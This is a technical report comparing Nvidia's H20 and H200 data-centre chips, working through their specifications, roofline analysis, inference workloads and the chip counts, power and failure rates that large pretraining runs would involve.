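# Nvidia's H20 and H200 compared as hardware for training and running AI models

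## The two chips and the numbers that separate them

The H20 and the H200 are Nvidia data-centre processors that AI developers use to train and run models. Both belong to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell, and both went on sale in 2024. The H200 is the strongest Hopper chip. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened Hopper chip, for Chinese customers so that it would stay within US export limits. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's computing speed but about 83% of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor.

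Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed much more than its memory speed, so you can't compare the two chips with a single number. One H200 can replace six or seven H20s in AI work that is mostly arithmetic. When the work is mostly fetching data from memory, an H20 comes close to an H200's performance at roughly a third of the price.

### One die, two products

The die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's arithmetic. Nvidia's *Supported GPUs*, a table in its technical documentation, lists the same die, the GH100, for the H20, the H200 and the older H100. The think tank IFP says in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the H100 and the H200 compute equally fast and differ only in memory. So any figure for how far the H20 trails the H100 in arithmetic also applies to the H200.

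Nvidia's H20 has a full-sized die, the same size as the H100's, with most of the arithmetic capacity removed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists a performance density, or computing performance per unit of die area, of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100, which differ by a factor of 6.7. The chips' raw speeds differ by the same factor, so their die areas must be equal.

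The H20 has more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100. AI chips keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die. The H100 has five stacks, and Nvidia's data sheet lists 80 GB of capacity and 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, or 16 GB and 0.67 TB/s per stack. Six such stacks would give 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s, which match the H20's figures, so Nvidia very probably added a sixth stack of the same memory. The H200 also has six stacks, but of a newer and faster type.

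Analysts noticed the extra bandwidth before the H20 reached any customer. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, and that it was more like Nvidia's next product than like the H100.

### What the specifications measure

The example throughout is Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

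*Computing speed.* Chip makers state speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). Llama 3 70B therefore performs about 1.4 quadrillion operations to read a 10,000-token prompt. At peak 8-bit speed, that takes 0.7 seconds on an H200 and 4.7 seconds on an H20.

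*Number formats.* A chip can store each number in 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Using fewer bits loses precision. For example, π becomes 3.140625 in BF16 and 3.25 in the more precise of the two common FP8 variants. But halving the bits doubles the speed of arithmetic on both chips and halves the space a model takes up. Neither chip can calculate in FP4, which arrived with Blackwell. IFP points out that a Hopper chip can still store a model's weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 8, which reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

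*Dense and sparse speed.* Nvidia's chips can work up to twice as fast on matrices, the tables of numbers that models multiply, if two of every four neighbouring entries are zero, because the chip skips the zeros. Ordinary models do not have this pattern unless developers prune them to fit it, so the useful figure is the dense speed, which is the speed on ordinary matrices. Nvidia nevertheless advertises the H200 with the sparse figures. Lenovo Press, which documents Lenovo's H200 servers, prints the dense and sparse speeds together: 990 and 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, and 1,979 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. Because 1,979 is both the sparse BF16 speed and the dense FP8 speed, readers who miss the footnote can easily mistake one for the other.

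*Memory capacity.* In FP8, the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 70 GB, which fits on either chip. The model also needs room for its KV cache, the stored data about earlier tokens that it rereads each time it produces a new one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts this cache at 42.9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. The total of 113 GB fits on one H200 but not on one H20, so an H20 user must split the model across two chips or shorten the text.

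*Memory bandwidth.* To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight of such a model from memory. Reading 70 GB takes at least 14.6 milliseconds on an H200 and 17.5 on an H20. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond even on the H20, so the H20's lower computing power adds almost no delay in this case.

*NVLink.* Large models do not fit on one chip, so the chips in a server, usually eight, share them and pass data to one another over Nvidia's NVLink connections at 900 GB/s each. Each chip computes part of every layer's result, sends it to the others, and waits for the exchange to finish. The 900 GB/s counts traffic in both directions. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives 450 GB/s for the same link because it counts one direction.

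### The specifications side by side

The H200 comes in two forms. The table uses the faster and more common one, the SXM module, and gives dense speeds throughout.

| | H20 | H200 (SXM) | H200 divided by H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 148 | 989 | 6.7 |
| FP8 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 |
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.2 |
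| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.0 |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |
| Approximate price | $11,500 | $30,000–35,000 | 2.6–3.0 |

Nvidia publishes a full specification for the H200 but appears to have no public data sheet for the H20. A prospective buyer (user 12150073) who asked for one in the Nvidia forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?* was told to contact the sales team. The H20 column therefore comes mainly from secondary sources. TweakTown took its figures from Nvidia's specifications before the chip's release. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, lists the same memory and NVLink figures for the H20s used in the study, along with the BF16 speed. The two sources agree wherever they overlap.

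The H20 supports NVLink, and both TweakTown and Gao and colleagues give it the full 900 GB/s. Some hardware databases wrongly describe it as a plug-in card without NVLink. Nvidia's documentation for its virtual-GPU software lists the part as "H20 SXM5 96GB", and SXM5 is the module format that mounts on Nvidia's eight-chip server boards, where NVLink joins the chips. With a slow link, the H20 would be a poor choice for any model too big for one chip, however good its memory.

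The prices are less precise than the other entries. IFP used $11,500 per H20 to convert Nvidia's 2025 sales into a number of chips, and the range for the H200 comes from Patel and Singh. Real prices vary with order size and supply. At these prices, the H200 provides 2.2 to 2.6 times as much computing speed per dollar as the H20, while the H20 provides 2.2 to 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H200. Per watt, the H200 has 3.8 times the computing speed and the H20 has about 1.5 times the bandwidth.

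### Why published comparisons disagree

Dividing the H200's computing speed by the H20's gives 6.7 in both BF16 and FP8. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a study of how to configure AI servers, describes the same gap as a cut to about 15% of the H100's speed. However, accounts of the H200's approval for export to China give several different multiples.

"Over six times" is the same ratio rounded down. IFP's "almost 6x" understates the gap between the H20 and the standard H200; its own FP8 figures, 1,979 and 296, give a ratio of 6.7. The most likely explanation is that IFP confused "times as fast" with "times faster", since a chip that is 6.7 times as fast is 5.7 times faster. IFP may instead have used the H200 NVL, a slower version for air-cooled servers, which is 5.6 times as fast as the H20.

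The largest multiple, which puts the H200 at 13 times the H20's computing performance, is an error that overstates the gap by a factor of two. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) compares the H200's sparse FP8 speed, 3,958 trillion operations per second, with the H20's dense FP8 speed, 296. The H20's sparse speed would be 592, which again gives a ratio of 6.7. The figure of 13 is likely to go on circulating because TechInsights is a well-known analyst of the chip industry.

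### The H20 with 141 GB

A second version of the H20 has as much memory as the H200. Engineers call it the H20-3e, after HBM3e, the newer type of memory that the H200 also has. Developers of open-source software for running models tune their programs for it separately from the ordinary H20. Because there are two versions, *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an account of how the Chinese company Ant Group runs a large model, specifies "H20-96G" for the hardware. Nvidia's public table of GPUs lists only the 96 GB version.

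The bandwidth of the 141 GB H20 is less certain than its capacity, but its memory configuration is a strong clue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals GH200 Grace Hopper GPU With 141GB of HBM3e* explains the 141 GB figure for another product with the same die. Nvidia installs six stacks of 24 GB, 144 GB in all, and makes 141 GB accessible so that fewer parts fail inspection. An H20 with 141 GB almost certainly has the same six stacks. Its bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s if Nvidia runs them at the same speed as on the H200, or still 4.0 TB/s if Nvidia holds them to the older H20's speed.

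The H20-3e matches the H200's memory capacity, and the H200's bandwidth is between 1.0 and 1.2 times as high, probably 1.0. The H200 still computes 6.7 times as fast, since only the memory differs between the two H20 versions. The H20-3e and H200 should therefore perform about equally on tasks limited only by memory. Test results for "the H20" need to be checked for which version was used, especially with long texts or many simultaneous users, where the H20-3e's additional 45 GB of memory can determine how much work the chip handles at once.

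### The kinds of work

Four kinds of work recur in any comparison of AI chips, and they load the arithmetic and the memory very differently.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Patel and Singh estimate that pretraining Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H200s running at full BF16 speed would finish that in a little over a week, while ten thousand H20s would take seven weeks. No real training run reaches full speed, so both times are lower bounds.

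A trained model runs in two phases, prefill and decode. When a user pastes in a contract and asks what the notice period is, the model first reads the whole contract at once (prefill) and then writes its answer token by token (decode). The earlier calculation for a 10,000-token prompt was an example of prefill, and the one for a single output token was an example of decode. Prefill is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic speed limits it, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens. In decode, the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, so the work is limited by memory bandwidth, or bandwidth-bound.

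Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. A model learning to program might read a bug report, edit the code and run the tests, and its score would depend on whether the tests pass. Gao and colleagues divide the process into rollout, scoring and training. Rollouts contain both prefill and decode, in proportions that depend on the task, and the training step requires a lot of arithmetic. The number of H20s needed to match one H200 in reinforcement learning therefore varies.

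The most useful way to compare the chips is by an exchange rate, the number of H20s that do the same work in the same time as one H200. Judging by the specifications, it ranges from about 1.2, when only memory bandwidth limits speed, to 6.7, when only arithmetic does. This assumes that the model fits into memory on both chips. If it fits on the H200 but not the H20, the number can be higher than speed alone would suggest.

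### Reading experiments that use the H800

Few published experiments test both the H20 and the H200. One exception is LMSYS's *HPC-Ops × SGLang* (2026), which presents software that the Chinese company Tencent uses to run its models, and reports results on the H20 and a validation on the H200. Most researchers who test the H20 work in China and compare it with the H800.

The H800 was Nvidia's earlier export version of the H100. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*, the US government barred its sale to China in October 2023, and Nvidia then developed the H20. Chinese companies kept the H800s they already had. The H800 has the same computing speed as the H100 and the H200, but it is a poor substitute for the H200 in memory capacity, memory bandwidth and NVLink speed. Gao and colleagues list these as 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s and 400 GB/s for the H800.

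How to convert an H800 result to the H200 depends on what limits the task. For compute-bound work, the result applies unchanged, so if one H800 does the work of six H20s, one H200 does too. For bandwidth-bound work, the H200 is 1.43 times as fast as the H800, the ratio of their bandwidths (4.8 to 3.35 TB/s). In pure decode, one H800 is worth only 0.84 of an H20 because it has less bandwidth, while one H200 is worth 1.2 H20s. Using an H800 decode result for the H200 without adjustment would therefore wrongly rank the H20 first. Tasks that mix the two kinds of work call for a factor between 1 and 1.43.

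When the smaller chip runs out of memory, the H200's speed advantage can exceed the factor of 1.43 that bandwidth accounts for. In Nvidia's tests with the model Llama 2 70B, the H200 was 1.9 times as fast as the H100, which has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the H800. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from the larger memory, since Nvidia had the H200 process 32 requests at once and the H100 only eight. These are the vendor's preliminary figures for a favourable case.

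The H800's slower NVLink also makes its results a lower estimate of what an H200 would do on jobs that spread one model over several chips. Such jobs can lose time on the H800's 400 GB/s link that they would not lose on an H200. The H20 has the faster link, so some of its good results against the H800 may come as much from NVLink as from memory.

Some experiments also compare equal spending instead of equal numbers of chips. Gao and colleagues put the cost of an H800 at 2.85 times that of an H20, so they ran six H20s against two H800s. Equal running times in this test would mean that each H800 did the work of three H20s.

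## Arithmetic intensity, which decides whether compute or memory bandwidth matters

One H200 does the work of 1.2 to 6.7 H20s, depending mostly on the task's arithmetic intensity. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves between the chip's memory and its processor.

To produce one token for one user, a chip running Llama 3 70B in FP8 reads 70 GB of weights and performs 140 billion operations, or 2 operations per byte. To produce a token for each of 100 users at once, it still reads the weights only once but does 100 times the arithmetic, so the intensity rises to 200. Ignoring the KV cache, the intensity in FP8 is twice the number of tokens that share each reading of the weights. In BF16 it equals the number of tokens, because each weight takes up two bytes. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale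 Your Model*, derives the same result from the dimensions of the matrices. The result holds as long as those dimensions are much larger than the number of tokens.

### The roofline rule and the ridge point

Every task needs some time for arithmetic (its operations divided by the chip's peak speed) and some time for memory traffic (its bytes divided by the bandwidth). A chip can fetch the next data while it computes with the last, so the two can overlap, but the task can't finish before the slower of them:

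running time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes ÷ bandwidth)

Dividing the number of operations by this minimum time gives the highest speed the chip can reach on the task:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × intensity)

Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced this rule for ordinary computer processors in *Roofline* (2008). On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof. They tested it with four programs on four computers, and none of the 16 results exceeded the limit. They counted only the bytes that travel to and from main memory, not data that a chip reads from the small caches on its own die.

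The slope meets the flat part at the ridge point, where arithmetic intensity equals peak compute speed divided by memory bandwidth. A task with lower intensity is bandwidth-bound, and one with higher intensity is compute-bound.

| | FP8 ridge point (operations per byte) | BF16 ridge point |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 | 37 |
| H200 | 1,979 ÷ 4.8 = 412 | 206 |
| H100 and H800 | 1,979 ÷ 3.35 = about 590 | 295 |

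Of the two chips, the H20 has the unusual ridge point. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which puts its ridge point at about 560 operations per byte.

The H20 reaches its full arithmetic speed once 37 tokens share each read of the weights, and the H200 once 206 do. These thresholds are the same in FP8 and BF16, because halving the bits doubles both the intensity and the ridge point. Storing the weights in 4 bits and doing the arithmetic in FP8 halves the thresholds to about 19 and 103 tokens.

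### How the H200's advantage grows with intensity

In FP8, and in trillions of operations per second, the H200 can reach the smaller of 1,979 and 4.8 × I, where I is the intensity. The H20 can reach the smaller of 296 and 4.0 × I. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of H20s per H200:

- For I below 74, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the ratio is 4.8 ÷ 4.0 = 1.2.
- For I between 74 and 412, arithmetic limits the H20 and bandwidth still limits the H200. The ratio is 4.8 × I ÷ 296, or I ÷ 61.7.
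- For I above 412, arithmetic limits both chips, and the ratio is 1,979 ÷ 296 = 6.7.

The table applies this to Llama 3 70B, again without the KV cache. The first two rows show decode for 5 and 75 simultaneous users, and the third shows prefill of a 500-token prompt.

| Tokens per reading of the weights | Intensity | H20 time | H200 time | H20s per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 17.5 ms (memory) | 14.6 ms (memory) | 1.2 |
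| 75 | 150 | 35.5 ms (arithmetic) | 14.6 ms (memory) | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 236 ms (arithmetic) | 35 ms (arithmetic) | 6.7 |

Going from 5 users to 75 adds no time on the H200 but doubles the time on the H20. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another, which makes it hard to predict one chip's performance from another's.

The curve also shows why one person can correctly call the H200 "six times as powerful" as the H20 while another correctly calls the H20 "about as good". The first description applies to work above 412 operations per byte, and the second to work below 74. Neither is an average, which would depend on how much of each kind of work the buyer has.

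### Testing the curve on real chips

Meng and Pan (2026) test this directly in *GQLA* using attention, the step in which a language model compares a new token with the earlier ones in its KV cache. Their design can compute attention in two ways that give the same answer. One reads a compact cache and performs 242 operations per byte, and the other reads a larger cache and performs 16. They ran both in BF16 on an H800, which has a ridge point of 295 at that precision, and on the 141 GB version of the H20, which has a ridge point of 31.

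| Operations per byte | H800 (queries per second) | H20, 141 GB (queries per second) | H800 ÷ H20, predicted | H800 ÷ H20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | 261,300 | 47,400 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 74,700 | 100,600 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The ranking reversed, as the roofline model predicts. Both chips reached between 73% and 93% of their theoretical speeds. They fell short by similar amounts in each test, so the shortfalls largely cancelled out in the ratio of their speeds.

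The second test also helps settle the bandwidth of the 141 GB H20. At 100,600 queries per second, the chip was reading about 4.2 TB of cache per second, more than the 4.0 TB/s of the 96 GB version. Meng and Pan list the 141 GB version's bandwidth as 4.8 TB/s, the same as the H200's.

Decode attention is compute-bound on the H20 for DeepSeek's models, because they use the compact form, whose intensity of 242 is more than six times the H20's BF16 ridge point. Patel and Singh describe decode attention as bandwidth-bound on essentially all current accelerators, which is true for models like Llama.

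In another experiment, Meng and Pan simulated splitting the compact form across eight chips, so that each chip did an eighth of the arithmetic but still read the whole cache. This lowers the intensity to about 30, where the H20 should be 1.4 times as fast as the H800, but the H800 was 3.3 times as fast. The H20's speed was almost the same whether the work was split across two, four or eight chips, so the program was probably padding each small share up to a fixed size. Only the H800 has arithmetic speed to spare for that padding. When they switched to the other way of computing attention, using a program from Tencent, the H20 was 1.3 times as fast as the H800. The roofline gives the speed that good software can approach, but software tuned for the H800 may fall far short of it on an H20.

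### Why decode leaves most of the arithmetic idle

Engineers often judge how well a chip is running by its model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of its peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. Bandwidth utilisation is the equivalent share for memory. Yihua Liu, in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, shows that the task and the chip fix the ratio between the two:

MFU ÷ bandwidth utilisation = intensity ÷ ridge point

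MFU is the number of operations divided by (time × peak speed), and bandwidth utilisation is the number of bytes divided by (time × bandwidth). Dividing MFU by bandwidth utilisation cancels the time and leaves operations per byte divided by the ridge point.

Liu applies it to H20s running decode on a large mixture-of-experts model for 64 users at once. The intensity is only about 11, because the chips read many weights that any given token doesn't use, as well as a separate KV cache for each user. If the software uses 80% of the bandwidth, MFU is 0.8 × 11 ÷ 74, or 12%. Using all of the bandwidth would raise it only to 15%. H200s doing the same task at 80% of their bandwidth would have an MFU of 2%, even though they would finish sooner.

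A low MFU in decode therefore does not show that the software is bad, and comparing the two chips by MFU would favour the slower one. Engineers can raise MFU by serving more users at once, but that changes the task. Liu recommends judging decode by bandwidth utilisation and prefill by MFU, because each measure could in principle reach 100% in that phase. Liu's rule of thumb, drawn from practice, is that decode software using over 70% of the bandwidth is close to its limit, and software using under 40% probably has a serious fault.

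### Where the rule falls short

No chip sustains its advertised speeds. On a cluster of H20s, Liu measured 81% of the datasheet bandwidth and 89% of the peak FP8 speed. The bandwidth figure comes from a simple copying test, which Liu plans to repeat with a better tool. At these measured speeds, the H20's ridge point rises only from 74 to 81. Liu did not test an H200, but *How To Scale Your Model* says that the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed, usually reaches 80–85% of its peak. If the H200 does the same, it is 6.0 to 6.4 times as fast as the H20 on compute-bound work, slightly below the datasheet ratio of 6.7.

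The H20 plausibly gets closer to its peak speed than the H200 does. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that Intel's Gaudi 2 reached a larger share of its own peak FP8 speed than the H100 did, especially on small matrices. The Gaudi 2's peak is less than half the H100's.

If a program fetched data and computed in strict turn, the two times would add up, and the task could take up to twice as long as the roofline minimum. Matching one H200 would then take 1.3 H20s at an intensity of 10, 2.7 at 150 and 5.1 at 1,000. Real programs fall between these figures and the earlier ones, so the curve has no sharp corners in practice.

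The H20 and H200 have the same NVLink speed, so time spent exchanging data between chips narrows the H200's lead. If a step needs 6.7 ms of arithmetic on H20s and 1 ms on H200s, followed by 1 ms of exchange on either, the totals are 7.7 ms and 2 ms. The H200s are then 3.9 times as fast overall, compared with 6.7 times for the arithmetic alone. Exchanges between servers are slower. When Liu's H20s combined their results, they achieved 43 GB/s on links rated at 100 GB/s per server, and even the smallest message took about 33 microseconds.

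A program starts many small operations for each token, and each start adds a short fixed delay, however fast the chip is. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured the effect by running models of 7 to 8 billion weights for a single user. In the main test, the L4, a cheap GPU with slow memory, achieved 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 achieved 27%. Chen then recorded the sequence of operations and replayed it as one, which removes most of the delay. This made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 1.03 times as fast.

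These delays explain only part of the H100's poor result. The replay cut its time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 ms, but reading the weights and cache should take about 4 ms. Chen also used standard PyTorch, and companies that serve models at scale use faster software. Still, any delay that is equal on the H20 and the H200 reduces the speedup from the H200's 20% advantage in bandwidth, and the effect is largest for small models with a single user.

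*Memory capacity.* Memory capacity limits the number of simultaneous users, which the roofline takes as given. After loading the FP8 weights of Llama 3 70B, an H20 has 26 GB left for KV caches and an H200 has 71 GB. A 4,000-token conversation needs about 1.3 GB, so the H20 has room for 19 users and the H200 for 52, if nothing else takes up memory. Reading the weights and the full cache takes about 24 ms on the H20 and 29 ms on the H200, so the H20 produces about 800 tokens per second and the H200 about 1,800. That is a ratio of 2.2 in work that is bandwidth-bound on both chips. Splitting the model across several chips reduces the H20's disadvantage, because the chips share one copy of the weights and have more room for caches. With two of each chip, the ratio falls to about 1.4, not counting the time the chips spend exchanging data.

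## Pretraining, where computing speed dominates

Pretraining is the workload least suited to the H20, because arithmetic speed limits both chips. On paper, it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H200. In practice, the H20 reaches a larger share of its theoretical speed than the H200 does, so a large run probably needs five or six H20s to replace each H200. Ant Group has almost certainly pretrained on H20s, but no developer appears to have documented a frontier-scale run that relied on them.

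### Why pretraining is compute-bound

The whole text already exists, as in prefill, so a chip loads each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens. Developers often train on sequences of 8,192 tokens. In BF16, one sequence of that length gives an arithmetic intensity of about 8,000 operations per byte, which is 40 times the H200's ridge point and 220 times the H20's.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models come closer to the limit. They divide many of their weights into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview uses eight of 256 routed experts for each token (Faisal, 2026, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*), so the average expert receives 256 tokens from an 8,192-token sequence. That is about a quarter more than the 206 tokens an H200 needs to reach full speed, and seven times the 37 an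 H20 needs. Developers can pool tokens from several chips at each expert, but rarely used experts still receive few. An H200 then leaves more of its arithmetic speed unused than an H20 does.

### The cost rule and a worked example

A simple rule gives the arithmetic that a training run requires:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the rule's factor of six. Each parameter, or weight, takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts the next token (the forward pass). Working out how to adjust the weights (the backward pass) takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four operations per weight. For Llama 3 70B and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches Patel and Singh's estimate.

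For an MoE model, the rule counts only the weights each token uses. It also leaves out the computation for comparing tokens in attention, which grows with the length of the text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this at about 2% of the total computation for Beam's pretraining.

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A model that uses 400 billion weights per token would need that much to learn from about 42 trillion tokens. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, and the developer expects an MFU of 40% in BF16:

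- H200: 10²⁶ ÷ (7.78 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 32,500 chips
- H20: 10²⁶ ÷ (7.78 × 10⁶ × 148 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 217,000 chips

An MFU of 40% is realistic for a model that uses all its weights for every token. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100 clusters.

| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, BF16, 40% MFU | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,500 | 217,000 |
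| Maximum power of the chips | 23 MW | 87 MW |
| Maximum power with servers | 41 MW | 150–210 MW |
| Price of the chips | $1.0–1.1 billion | $2.5 billion |

Including the rest of each server widens the power gap, because the H20 cluster fills about 27,000 servers and the H200 cluster about 4,100. Nvidia's own eight-chip H200 server, the DGX H200, draws up to 10.2 kW, of which the chips use 5.6 kW and the processors, network adapters, fans and other parts use 4.6 kW. An H20 server needs most of the same parts but less cooling, so its overhead is assumed in the table to be between 2.3 and 4.6 kW. Network switches and building cooling use additional power.

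Networking costs also rise with the number of chips. In the Blackwell cluster that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes, every eight-chip server has one 400-gigabit network port per chip. At one port per chip, the H20 cluster would need 217,000 ports and the H200 cluster 32,500. A buyer could spend less on H20 networking, since a slower chip needs less bandwidth. The H20 servers in Liu's tests had a quarter of the Blackwell servers' network bandwidth.

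Arithmetic in FP8 is twice as fast, so at 40% of the FP8 peak the same run would need about 16,000 H200s (11 MW of chip power) or 109,000 H20s (43 MW). Real runs gain much less, because FP8 doesn't shorten the time chips spend waiting for one another and speeds up only part of the other work. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), 1,024 H100s trained DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, in FP8 at 368 trillion operations per second each, or 19% of the FP8 peak. At that speed the example run would need 35,000 H200s, slightly more than the BF16 estimate. Ant Group reports in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) that FP8 improved utilisation by about 15% over BF16 for its trillion-parameter model Ling-1T.

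FP8 probably helps the H20 more than the H200. If an H200 spends half its time on arithmetic and half on other steps that take equally long on both chips, doubling its arithmetic speed makes it 1.33 times as fast. An H20 doing the same work becomes 1.77 times as fast, because it spends 87% of its time on arithmetic.

### Measured utilisation

The ratio of 6.7 assumes that both chips reach the same MFU, but the H20 should reach a higher one. Relative to its arithmetic speed, it has 5.6 times the H200's memory bandwidth and 6.7 times its NVLink speed, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data. An H20 cluster for the example run would also have 4.5 times as much total memory as the H200 cluster. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, which can repeat the whole forward pass and doesn't count towards MFU. With more memory, they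 could skip some of this recomputation.

Nvidia's earlier A100 and its successor, the H100, show how large this effect can be. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's BF16 speed but only about 1.5 times its memory and NVLink bandwidth. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found the best configuration for each chip and measured an MFU of 59.7% on the A100 and 40.8% on the H100. The H100 therefore trained only 2.2 times as fast as the A100.

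In *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), ByteDance engineers trained Mixtral-8×7B, an MoE model, separately on 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s, and found that MFU was lower on chips with higher peak speeds. They attribute this to steps such as sorting tokens by expert, which depend on memory bandwidth, and to matrix multiplications that are also limited by memory. An H200 would probably do somewhat better than the H800 because its NVLink is faster.

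Direct comparisons of the H20 and the H200 in training are rare. *RoutePack* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Ant Group, using an MoE model that uses 1.3 billion of its 7.9 billion weights for each token. Eight H200s trained on 92,400 tokens per second, eight ordinary H20s on 42,400, and eight of the 141 GB version on 47,100. The H200 was only 2.2 times as fast as the ordinary H20. By the rule of six, the MFU was about 9% on the H200 and 28% on the H20. With so little arithmetic per token, the H200 was idle most of the time. The two H20 versions have the same arithmetic speed, so the 11% difference between them must come from memory.

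The ratio of 2.2 that Shen and colleagues measured is a poor guide to frontier pretraining, because it comes from the training step of reinforcement learning, on texts of uneven length and with a model far smaller than a developer would train on thousands of chips. It does show that the ratio can fall well below 6.7.

The A100 is probably the better guide for a large run. It has about twice the H20's arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth, so an H20 should be able to match the A100's MFU of 60%. If the H200 stays at 40%, the example run needs 145,000 H20s, or 4.5 for each H200 it would otherwise use. That figure doesn't account for the difficulties of a larger cluster.

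Peak speed can be an even less reliable guide when comparing chips of different designs. *H2* (2025) compared four chips, labelled only A to D, by training a model with 100 billion weights on 256 of each. Chip D had the highest peak speed but processed only 99.5 tokens per second, against 143.7 for chip B, because of limits in memory and communication. Such a reversal is unlikely between the H20 and the H200 because they share a die, an NVLink speed and Nvidia's software.

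### Spreading a run over nearly seven times as many chips

Most chips in a training run process different sequences, then combine their results into one adjustment of the weights. The sequences used for one adjustment are called a batch. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more sequences only slightly increases how much each adjustment improves the model, so a developer can't make good use of more and more chips just by enlarging the batch.

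Each chip loses little speed as a cluster grows, as long as the batch can grow too. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes the training of a model with about two trillion weights, where each chip kept 98.2% of its speed when the cluster grew from 4,096 to 12,288 chips. ByteDance's older system, described in *MegaScale* (2024), also scaled almost linearly when its engineers enlarged the batch along with the cluster.

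Each chip loses more speed as the cluster grows if the batch size stays fixed. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, each chip kept 91.7% of its speed when the cluster doubled from 6,144 to 12,288 chips. In *MegaScale-MoE*, ByteDance's engineers trained 5.2 times as fast with six times as many H800s, going from 240 to 1,440. They split the model's layers among groups of chips that pass data along like an assembly line. Some groups sit idle while the line fills and empties, and this idle time is a larger share of the total when each line has fewer sequences to process.

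If losses continue at these rates, each chip in a cluster with 6.7 times as many chips would run 15–21% slower. That raises the previous estimate of 4.5 H20s per H200 to between 5.2 and 5.7, or 170,000 to 184,000 H20s for the example run. This may overstate the loss. In a fixed-batch test in *MegaScale*, MFU fell only from 59.1% to 55.2% as the cluster grew to 12,288 chips. All these experiments also added chips of the same speed, so each chip had less arithmetic to do between exchanges. An H20 would also have a smaller share of the work, but because it is slower, it would take about as long as an H200 with a larger share. On the other hand, the largest of these clusters had 12,288 chips, and the trend may not hold for one 14 times as large.

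The number of sequences in a batch also determines how many chips must share each one. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used 12,288 sequences of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 100 million tokens per batch. At that size, each sequence would be split across about three H200s or 18 H20s. The H20 run would have to spread every sequence over several eight-chip servers and rely on the slower links between them.

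The more chips a run uses, the more often a failure stops it. If each chip, with its share of the server and cabling, causes one stop every six years, roughly the rate Meta reported for the H100s that trained Llama 3, the cluster of 32,500 H200s would stop about every 97 minutes and the cluster of 217,000 H20s about every 15 minutes. If each stop loses five minutes, the H200s lose 5% of their time and the H20s a third. Restarts can significantly slow even ordinary runs. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the slow period after each restart reduced average MFU from 21% to 18%.

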